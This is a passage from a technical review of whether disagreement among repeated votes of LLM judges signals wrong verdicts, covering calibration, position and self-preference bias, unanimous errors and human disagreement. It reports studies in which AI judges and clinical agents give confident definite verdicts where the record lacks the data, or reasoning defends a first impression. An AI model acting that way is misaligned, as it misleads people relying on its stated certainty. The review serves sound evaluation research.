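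The paper's main text groups GPT-OSS with Qwen as underconfident, but its appendix describes GPT-OSS as overconfident. The appendix must be right, at least on code. GPT-OSS was right on 53% of the code pairs and had an ECE of 0.30, so underconfidence would require an average vote share of about 23%, which is barely possible even for a judge choosing among five verdicts. Overconfidence would put the average at about 83%. On JudgeBench, the published averages fit either description.

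### Temperature and the number of votes

Radharapu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and between 5 and 30 votes, then kept the settings that worked best for most judges, so the table shows vote share near its best. Calibration was worst at temperature 0, as one would expect, because runs at that temperature mostly repeat each other, which pushes the vote share toward 1 and the ECE toward the judge's error rate. Calibration improved up to a temperature of 0.7 and got worse at higher settings.

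More surprisingly, the ECE was lowest at ten votes for most judges, and the judges tended to become more overconfident as votes were added. This is a reason not to expect better calibration from 30 votes than from ten. Small samples exaggerate agreement, so the average share of the majority should fall as votes are added. Overconfidence can then grow only if the accuracy of the majority verdicts falls even more. This can happen when a judge leans slightly toward the wrong answer on many items.

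### Weak judges give weak warnings

A poorly calibrated score can still rank errors well, so the ECE figures don't show whether a developer could use the margin to choose verdicts for review. The same paper's closest test of ranking compares AUROCs on JudgeBench, including one for a measure called semantic entropy. This is normally the entropy of several sampled outputs after grouping those that mean the same thing. If the outputs are verdicts for A or B, the groups are the votes for each, and the entropy ranks items exactly as the margin does.

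It isn't certain that these figures measure votes, however. Radharapu and colleagues list semantic entropy among the methods that need only a single run, and they don't explain how they applied it to verdicts. The next table pairs their AUROCs with the judges' accuracy in the single-run test:

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
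| Llama 8B | 55% | 0.547 | 0.468 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 55% | 0.542 | 0.535 |
| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 67% | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 78% | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.656 | 0.692 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Entropy was a better warning of errors for the more accurate judges. There is good reason to expect this if the entropy does come from votes. A judge that is right 55% of the time leans toward the wrong answer on almost as many items as it leans toward the right one. If the two kinds of lean are about equally strong, the error rate is near one half at every vote margin. A more accurate judge leans toward the wrong answer on fewer items, and noise can account for a larger share of its remaining errors.

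A weak judge can be wrong more often than right. *LLMBar* is a benchmark that includes adversarial tests of whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right on *LLMBar* 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The study attributes the small gains to correlated errors, and suggests considering how independent the errors are before deciding how many votes to collect. Always accepting the majority verdict from such a judge is a bad policy unless the margin is exceptionally informative.

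Difficulty matters for a single judge too. These are the results for J1 Llama 8B on the five parts of PPE Correctness. The last column estimates the average vote share by adding the ECE to the accuracy. This estimate is correct if the judge was overconfident at every level of agreement, and too high otherwise.

| Type of pair | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH) | 72% | 0.080 | 80% |
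| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65% | 0.206 | 86% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56% | 0.285 | 85% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55% | 0.358 | 90% |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 54% | 0.383 | 92% |

By this estimate, J1 Llama 8B agreed with itself more on code, where it was barely better than chance, than on math, where it did best. We would want the opposite, with more split votes on the harder material. The estimates are rough because the accuracies come from a prompt that also asked for a confidence score. But they fit Ding's conclusion, from work on problem solving, that agreement indicates correctness only under some conditions.

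### Escalating on the spread of grades

When a judge grades each answer separately, the nearest equivalent of a close vote is a wide spread of grades. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using about 1,750 items from RewardBench 2, each with four responses to a prompt. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 graded every response eight times on a scale of 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with built-in reasoning turned off. The response with the highest average grade won, and the verdict was correct if the benchmark labeled that response as the right one.

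Averaging eight grades per response, instead of using one, raised the share of items on which the full-size model picked the right response from 71.7% to 81.5%. For the smallest model, nano, the share rose from 52.3% to 71.4%. Some of the gain came from breaking ties. The full-size model's grades tied on 20.4% of the items with one round of grading and on 4.5% after averaging eight.

The spread was much less useful as a warning. Its correlation with correctness was −0.13, so widely spread grades went with slightly more errors. Its AUROC was about 0.60, rising to 0.64 when the prompt included a criterion written for the type of task. Lail and Markham call this a weak but measurable signal.

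They then used the spread of the mid-sized model's grades to decide when to consult the full-size model. One method chose how many full-size grades each response should get. Another blended the two models' average grades, giving the full-size model more weight where the mid-sized one was less consistent. The table compares them with simpler options:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost (one full-size grade per response = 1) |
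|---|---|---|
| Full-size model, one grade | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Mid-sized model, eight grades | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Mid-sized model, eight grades, with criteria | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Spread decides number of full-size grades, at most two on average | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Full-size model, eight grades | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Full-size model, eight grades, with criteria | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Spread decides how to blend the two models | 80.2% | 6.1 |

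The two methods that use the spread were tested on only about 340 held-out items, so their accuracies are uncertain by 4 to 5 percentage points. The blend reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it, but its advantage disappeared on new items. Grading every response twice with the full-size model reached 77.3%, and choosing the number of grades by spread did no better.

One problem was that escalation could add little accuracy. With eight grades each, the full-size model was only 2.3 points more accurate than the mid-sized one. The models also differed in which responses they graded inconsistently. The correlation between their spreads was 0.42 for the mid-sized and full-size models, and 0.11 for nano and the full-size model. A more accurate grade for one response also often doesn't change the winner, which depends on how all four responses compare.

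This last point is also why the study is only indirect evidence about vote margins. Suppose the grades for the best response range from 5 to 9, while the other three get a 2 every time. The spread is wide, but the same response wins every round, so the vote margin is 1. If two responses each get a mix of 8s and 9s, both spreads are narrow, but the winner changes from round to round. Counting which response came first in each of the eight rounds would give a true vote margin, which might predict errors better than the spread did.

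### The best result for the margin

The most favorable evidence comes from a company that sells predictions about web design. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 past A/B tests from screenshots, voting 16 to 20 times on each. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and records which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. The reference label was the version that had won.

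The new version of the page won 76% of the time in this collection, so always picking it would look impressively accurate. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement between judge and label, and *p*ₑ is the rate one would expect if the judge had made the same number of picks for each side at random. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Many of the original tests had too few visitors to establish a winner, so the table also gives results for the tests with a statistically significant winner, with intervals in brackets:

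| Verdicts accepted | Share of tests | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

Accepting only verdicts with a margin of at least 0.6 (a vote of 8 to 2 or wider) nearly tripled kappa on the significant tests. Nine votes were enough to keep most of the benefit. If this holds up, filtering by margin turns a judge with almost no demonstrable skill into one with some skill on half of the cases.

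These results call for caution because the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and Dooskin examined several cut-offs, including 0.6, on the same data. Kappa on the significant tests was lower for unanimous verdicts than for those with a margin of at least 0.6. This would fit a judge that consistently picks the wrong page in some tests, making its unanimous votes less reliable than its lopsided ones, but the intervals are too wide to tell. The judge also voted on both orders of the screenshots, after an earlier check found that it favored the second image, so some close votes may reflect that position bias rather than uncertainty about the pages.

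Dooskin also tried to confirm the result on 109 tests that the judge had not seen, with the decision rule fixed in advance. This time only the 33 unanimous verdicts counted. They were right 75.8% of the time, but the new version had won 93.9% of those tests, so the kappa was −0.100. The judge picked the old version six times and was wrong every time, and it picked the new version in both tests that the old version had won. Dooskin calculated that a proper test would need about 140 unanimous verdicts, so this one neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding.

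Dooskin also estimates that 16 votes in this study carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between votes, close to the 0.52 in the worked example with clear, borderline and misleading items.

### Other kinds of disagreement

If repeated runs produce too few useful splits, one could look for disagreement elsewhere. Two studies roughly indicate how much better this might work.

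In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four open models to compare pairs of answers twice, once in each order, without written reasoning. They used 2,000 pairs with human preference labels from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. One confidence score was whether the two verdicts agreed, and the other was the judge's probability for each answer, averaged over the two orders. The averaged probabilities had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than agreement did for every judge on every benchmark. Two votes can only agree or disagree, while the probabilities also distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Using the probabilities helps only when a judge answers without written reasoning.

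*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested whether disagreement among different judges predicts wrong majority verdicts. It measured disagreement as the vote entropy of panels with 5 to 17 judge models on five benchmarks, and the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Accepting only the half of the items with the least disagreement lowered the error rate from 23% to 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and from 34% to 25% on Chatbot Arena. The best of these results are better than those for repeated votes from one judge and the worst are no better, but the items and judges differ.

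### Mixing easy and hard items

The apparent value of a margin also depends on which items a study pools. Suppose a judge has two sets of 1,000 items:

- On the easy set, 5% of its verdicts are wrong and 5% of its votes split.
- On the hard set, 40% of its verdicts are wrong and 40% of its votes split.

Suppose also that, within each set, split and unanimous verdicts are wrong equally often. The margin has an AUROC of 0.5 on either set. But when we combine the two sets, 36% of the split verdicts are wrong, compared with 19% of the unanimous ones, and the AUROC rises to 0.59. It rises only because the margin helps indicate which set an item belongs to, which the developer probably knew already.

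Differences between categories could explain part of the AUROC of 0.60 that Lail and Markham found for the spread of grades. With eight grades per response, the full-size model was right on 92.1% of the safety items but only 44.7% of the precise instruction-following items. If grades also varied more in the harder categories, the spread would predict errors across the whole benchmark even if it predicted nothing within a category.

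Pooling can also make the margin look like a worse predictor of errors than it is. A judge like J1 Llama 8B, which seems to agree with itself most on the material it judges worst, would have more unanimous verdicts in the hard set. Combining the sets could then hide a link between close votes and wrong verdicts within each one.

Calibration figures have the same problem. GPT-OSS had an ECE of 0.10 on PPE Correctness as a whole, but 0.02 on the math pairs and 0.30 on the code pairs. A developer who relied on the overall figure would trust the judge's vote share far too much on code. Checking the error rate at each margin separately for each type of item avoids this, though it takes more labelled data.

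## When do all the votes agree and the verdict is still wrong?

A unanimous error is an item on which all the votes agree on the wrong verdict. In the f(2) example, this would be a 10 to 0 vote for the wrong answer, B, and someone who saw only that vote would have no reason to check the arithmetic. The misleading items in the earlier three-group example mostly produced similarly lopsided votes.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, counted these errors by running AI agents three times on each of 148 questions about hospital patients' records. The agents assessed records rather than other models' answers, but they also had to choose from a fixed set of verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. The count uses a simple identity:

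$$\text{agreement} = \text{share right on every run} + \text{share wrong in the same way on every run}$$

| Model | All three runs agree | Right every time | Same wrong verdict every time | Error rate when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.4% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 60.8% | 15.5% | 20% |
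| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 30% |

Agreement alone can't separate the two parts. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with itself on 116 cases and GPT-5.5 on 114, so Sol looks slightly more dependable. But Sol repeated a wrong verdict on 28 of its cases, and GPT-5.5 on only 20 of its own. (The sample is too small to rank the two models.)

Disagreement was still a useful warning. When the three runs disagreed, 50% to 64% of those runs were wrong, depending on the model. But about half to two-thirds of all wrong runs came from cases where the model gave the same wrong verdict in all three runs. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many cases that couldn't be settled from the record, so these error rates may be higher than on a more typical mix of cases.

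A developer who also knows the accuracy of single votes can narrow down the share of items on which the judge is unanimously wrong. Suppose a judge with two options votes ten times per item, is unanimous on 90% of items, and is wrong in 15% of all votes. Each split item has between one and nine wrong votes, so split items account for 1 to 9 of those 15 percentage points. Unanimous errors account for the rest, so they make up between 6% and 14% of all items.

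### A judge that always picks the first answer

Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer comes first, and the prompt always shows answer B first. The table compares this judge with two others, under two ways of collecting ten votes:

| Judge | B first in all ten runs | B first in five runs, A first in five |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 10–0 for B | 5–5 |
| Always picks B | 10–0 for B | 10–0 for B |
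| Picks at random | about 5–5 | about 5–5 |

With a fixed order, a judge that always picks the first answer has a margin of 1 on every item and is wrong whenever the better answer comes second. Swapping the order in half the runs lowers the margin to 0, so a developer who escalates close votes would catch the problem. Counting the votes separately for each order can also distinguish this judge from one that picks at random. The position-following judge gives all five votes to B in one order and all five to A in the other, while the random judge usually splits its votes in both.

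Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found small judges that usually picked whichever answer came first when forced to answer at once. Some evaluation software forces this by comparing the probabilities of the two verdict letters at the first token, even if the judge would have started with another word. Qwen3 judges would have started with another word on 924 pairs of answers. When forced, they picked the same position in both orders on 829 of these pairs, and it was the first position on 827. When the judges could write before answering, they picked the same position in both orders only 47.5% of the time.

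Repeating identical requests can miss most of a judge's position bias. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When the study repeated 493 identical comparisons, Jev picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order of the two items changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one set and 8.5% in another. In the second set, Jev had almost no average preference for either position, so the bias must have favored the first item in some pairs and the second in others.

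Claude Haiku 4.5 may be an even clearer case. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries in both orders, and the order affected Haiku's response in 908 comparisons. In 794 of those, Haiku picked whichever summary came second both times, and in one it picked whichever came first both times. Yet when Ayyagari repeated identical requests to Haiku at temperature 0, its verdicts almost never changed.

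The size of position bias varies widely between judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose a winner picked the same position in both orders on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Norman and colleagues used both orders equally often and measured how far each judge's rate of picking one position was from 0.5. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the highest repeatability in their tests. This means Qwen picked its preferred position about 69% of the time.

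Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, directly compared fixed and varied orders of the five possible scores listed in a judge's prompt. The judges graded one text at a time. When every score appeared equally often in every position, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time on a set of summaries, and the score listed first 11.5% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be 20%.

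Xu and colleagues then had each judge grade every text ten times, with the scores listed either in one fixed order or in a balanced set of orders. Averages from the balanced orders correlated better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were never clearly worse. The correlation rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the gains came mainly with strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Varying the order seems clearly worthwhile for anyone already collecting ten votes, since it adds almost no expense.

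### Preferences for length, style and source

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a bias toward something in the answers themselves. In the f(2) example, a judge that always picks the fuller solution will vote 10 to 0 for B in either order.

Judges' preference for longer answers is a well-known worry, but it may be weak in newer judges. Norman and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers for all 21 judges, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A correlation over a whole benchmark can still hide opposite preferences on different kinds of items, such as a preference for long essays and short code.

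A judge may also favor its own outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work that found this bias, and a possible explanation. Judges seem to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. This would bias every run in the same direction, because every run uses the same model.

A label attached to an answer can sway the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told judges that one answer came from a human and the other from a language model, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted verdicts toward the answer labeled human, by 4% in one setting and 16% in another. Judges also consistently favored answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. Resampling cannot reveal a label's effect if the label stays the same in every run.

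### Facts and skills that every run lacks

A judge can only penalize a flaw it detects. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They made small edits to the claims, for example changing a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to say that it improves performance in all basins. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the correct verdict.

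The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. In the other 68% or so of those cases, the judge gave both versions of the claim the same verdict, so at least one verdict was wrong. The study didn't resample verdicts, but judges that barely react to rewording would probably repeat most of these errors. All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim sound more certain.

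Sometimes nobody has the missing fact. One case in *CliniCARE-Bench* concerned a patient with liver disease who might have had an infection in the fluid around the abdominal organs. No doctor had tested the fluid, so the correct verdict was that the record lacked the necessary data. Thirteen of 16 agents gave a definite verdict anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol answered no even though its response noted the missing data.

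Across the benchmark's 750 cases, the agents often gave a definite verdict when the record couldn't settle the case, doing so in 21% to 55% of such cases. They made the opposite mistake, declining to decide a case that the record did settle, only 7% to 17% of the time.

### Misread instructions

If a judge misunderstands its criteria, it can make the same mistake in every run. One question in *CliniCARE-Bench* asks whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and the criteria require checking every blood test in that period. A judge that looks only at the first test will miss every injury that shows up later. When clinicians reviewed reports from three strong models, misapplied criteria made up 38% of the errors they marked in one sample and 53% in another. Missed evidence made up 24% in both.

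In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found what may be a misreading shared by several judges. They gave three LLM judges and Jev the same written criteria for essays by English learners. Human raters had put 36.3% of the grades in the top two levels. No LLM judge put more than 4.2% there, and neither did Jev with either of the two ways they asked it. Exact agreement with the human grades was 14% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 15% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Taking more votes from such a judge would mostly repeat grades that are too low.

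Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Rounding also contributes, since nearly half of the human grades fell exactly between two levels and the study rounded them up. But Decider, another decision model, read the same criteria and matched 51.0% of the grades, about as many as one human rater would. It was therefore possible to apply the criteria as the humans did, but why Decider succeeded is unclear.

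### Reasoning that defends a first impression

A judge's written reasoning can defend a hasty preference instead of correcting it, which *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) calls "advocacy". For example, a judge that initially favors answer B might accept each of B's steps as plausible without redoing the subtraction.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured how early a model settles on a wrong answer. The study took image-based multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly, cut off its reasoning at several points, and checked which option the model favored at each. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was in the lead by the midpoint and kept that lead. In the rest, the model settled on it later, so early commitment explains only some of the errors.

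The small judges that Villuri and colleagues tested also rarely reversed an opening verdict. When they began with a verdict letter and then kept writing, their final verdict matched it on 94.5% to 100% of pairs. They may have been defending their first choice, or they may just have had a clear preference to begin with.

If an LLM judge commits to a verdict early, its error will be unanimous only if every run commits to the same wrong verdict. Otherwise the votes will split, however confident the reasoning in each run sounds.

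### Larger and more consistent models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, the question-answering equivalent of unanimous wrong verdicts. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

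Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors. If judges follow the same pattern, a better judge will make fewer errors that a close vote can reveal. This fits Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than its smaller versions did, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong.

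Tan and colleagues also compared how well four methods detect the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
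| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. Self-consistent errors have little or no entropy, so they can't rank as riskier than correct answers, and any correct answer that varied will rank as riskier. The other three methods don't rely on disagreement between samples, so their losses are more informative. They suggest that a model's self-consistent errors tend to score as high-confidence by other measures too.

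*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, ICML 2026) reports a related pattern. In tests covering 491 concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then check whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite an exam question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then have to solve it. They then measured how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

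The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (*p* = 0.036). But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (*p* = 0.66).

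That second result matters more for the vote margin, which compares items judged by the same model. The study also measured agreement between two tasks rather than between repeated votes. Its main result comes from only ten models, and removing one of the 12 consistency tests made it much weaker. The main result is a reason not to choose a judge for its consistency, but it provides little evidence about whether one judge's unanimous verdicts are reliable.

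### When other judges repeat the error

If a confident error came from chance, a different judge would be no more likely than usual to repeat it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on seven datasets with graded scales. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each, 84 in total, and compared them with the three LLM judges' answers on the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. The expected rate for independent errors was 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human grade.

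The figure stayed between 94.8% and 97.2% when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, reasoned for longer, or came from a more expensive tier. It was 86.5% for Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Some of these errors may be disputable. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so the judges may all have picked a reasonable grade that differed from the raters' average. Random slips are still an unlikely explanation, because judges with quite different designs gave the same answers.

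Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on open questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Some of the contrast is expected, because a trivia question has many more possible wrong answers than a grading scale does. Tan and colleagues also required every sample from the second model to match, which is a stricter test.

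Errors also overlap when different judges vote as a panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten different judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### When unanimous verdicts are nearly always right

Unanimous errors can't be more common than errors in single runs, so a very accurate judge makes few of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the JudgeBench labels, so its unanimous errors could make up at most 3.6% of the items, unless its accuracy was lower in repeated runs.

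Unanimity also predicted agreement with clinicians in the process that produced the reference labels for *CliniCARE-Bench*. Three models from different companies judged each case, and clinicians then reviewed a sample. The clinicians reached the same verdict in all 46 cases where the models had been unanimous, and agreed with the majority in 18 of the 24 where the models had split 2 to 1.

Versions of the same three models, each running three times on its own, were wrong on 18% to 20% of the cases where their runs agreed. The panel combined separate models and also received the full decision rules, including thresholds, time limits and exceptions, while the agents running alone got only the question and had to find the relevant medical guidelines themselves. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences, but the overlap Rao and Callison-Burch found suggests using different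 models may not be enough without clear rules.

The result may also make the panel look more accurate than it is. A sample of 46 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. The clinicians worked from the models' reports rather than searching the patient records, so they could have missed anything that all three models missed.

Repeated runs of one model could also be reliable when the record clearly supported a verdict. On the 50 cases where the correct verdict was yes, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in all three runs on 39 and wrong in all three on 2. On the 39 cases where the data were missing, it was right in all three runs on 22 and wrong in all three on 14. But a developer who sees three votes for yes can't tell from the votes alone whether the record clearly supports that verdict or the data are missing.

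## Can a split vote mean that there is no single right answer?

The f(2) question has one correct answer, so when a judge splits 6 to 4 over it, some of the runs got the arithmetic wrong. But many verdicts concern things nobody can check. Suppose two answers suggest how to turn down a wedding invitation, one in two brisk sentences and the other in a warm paragraph. A 6 to 4 split over these may reflect the judge's uncertainty about which answer people prefer, or it may reflect disagreement among people themselves.

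Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge and *aleatoric* if no knowledge could remove it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a fair coin as an example of the aleatoric kind, since no amount of training data would let a model predict the toss. Ambiguous language has a similar effect. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the championship. A clear question about an obscure fact, by contrast, has only epistemic uncertainty.

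A judge's aleatoric uncertainty comes mostly from disagreement among competent people. Its epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a fact or not knowing how those people would choose. A better judge or more human labels could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Variation across repeated votes mixes the two, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes about sampled outputs in general.

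### When people divide 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of people prefer the warm reply and 40% prefer the brisk one, and a benchmark takes its reference label from one person chosen at random. The table shows how often different ways of choosing would match that label.

| Way of choosing | Chance of matching the label |
|---|---|
| Always pick the warm reply | 60% |
| Majority of ten runs, from a judge that picks the warm reply in 60% of runs | 55% |
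| One run of the same judge | 52% |
| Ask another person chosen at random | 52% |
| Always pick the brisk reply | 40% |

A judge that always picks the majority side is marked wrong 40% of the time, and no judge can do better. If a judge picks the brisk reply only because it came first, it still has a 40% chance of being marked right by luck.

Using more raters makes the label more stable, but slowly. If the label is the majority choice of three people, the best possible judge is still wrong 35% of the time. With five people the error rate is 32%, and it takes about a hundred to bring it down to 2%. Even then, 40% of people still prefer the brisk reply.

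Scoring against one person's preference can also make the margin look like a good predictor of errors when none of the errors are avoidable. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on 500 items and 95 to 5 on another 500. Suppose also that a judge's long-run vote shares match these splits exactly, and that it votes often enough for its majority verdict to always be the one most people prefer. It will be marked wrong on 200 of the close items and 25 of the others. The margin has an AUROC of 0.75 and the vote share is perfectly calibrated, but no better judge could have avoided any of the 225 errors. If a developer sends the 500 close verdicts to a human, the number of errors on them rises from 200 to 240, because a second person matches the label only 52% of the time.

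Scoring against the majority preference has the opposite problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also uses an example in which people split 60 to 40. A model that is 100% confident in the majority side has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of people who disagree. By the same standard, a judge whose votes split 60 to 40 would look underconfident.

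The standard used to validate judges can change which one looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when validation allowed for items with more than one reasonable rating.

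### Do judges split where people split?

If close votes measure human disagreement, a judge's vote share should be near the share of people who agree with its verdict. Ni and colleagues tested this with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. At least four people had labelled each item. The models labelled each item ten times, and in a separate test they estimated what percentage of people would choose each label.

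The stated percentage was closer than the vote share to the human share in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on items that divided people. Votes were better at predicting which label most people chose.

The chatbot preferences, from the HelpSteer2 dataset, are the closest to ordinary judging. On pairs where at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority, the models' votes were usually much too lopsided. Their vote shares differed from the human shares by 0.29 to 0.47 on average, depending on the model and prompt. Always answering 50–50 would have been off by at most 0.17, though that comparison is somewhat unfair because these pairs were selected for disagreement.

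Close votes were also weak predictors of which pairs people would disagree on. For Llama 70B with written reasoning, the correlation between the variance of its votes and the variance of the human labels was 0.124 on randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs. With stated percentages, it was 0.205.

These results may understate how well votes can track disagreement. Ni and colleagues prompted the models to predict the most likely human label, so a model that correctly estimated a 60 to 40 split among people should have voted for the majority side every time. The votes of a judge asked which answer is better might split more as people do. The measured split among people is also rough when it comes from only four or five of them.

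In their work on the judgment distribution, Wang and colleagues found similarly weak links using token probabilities instead of repeated votes. On 961 pairs from MT-Bench, the spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.19 to 0.27 with human disagreement. These pairs had only about 2.6 human judgments each, so even a perfect judge would have had a modest correlation. When GPT-4o rated single answers from HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness but about zero for complexity and verbosity. There was no correlation on HelpSteer2's preference pairs, where the judge had a severe position bias.

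### Training a judge to predict the split

A judge can learn to predict how people split even if each training item has only one person's label. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) had judges state a probability that answer B is better. The reward, based on the Brier score, was 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the label, which was 1 for B and 0 for A. If 60% of people prefer B, a judge that states 60% gets an average reward of 0.76, while one that states 100% gets 0.60. Any single label may be unrepresentative, but over many items the judge's average reward is highest when it states the true share of people who prefer B.

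The table gives the mean squared error between the judges' figures and the target shares, before and after this training.

| Source of the probability | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, 10 runs | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Vote share, 30 runs | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Stated probability, with reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Stated probability, after training | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Tripling the number of votes barely reduced the error in the vote shares, so most of that error came from the judges' biases rather than from too few votes. Training on 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each.

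However, the target shares came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. It voted ten times on each evaluation pair while playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn to predict another model's spread of votes. Li and colleagues also tested the trained judges on 1,000 items labeled by three human experts, but only checked whether the judges matched the majority. The trained Gemma did so 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) describes another way to train judges, using the distribution of human ratings as the target.

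### Separating ignorance from disagreement

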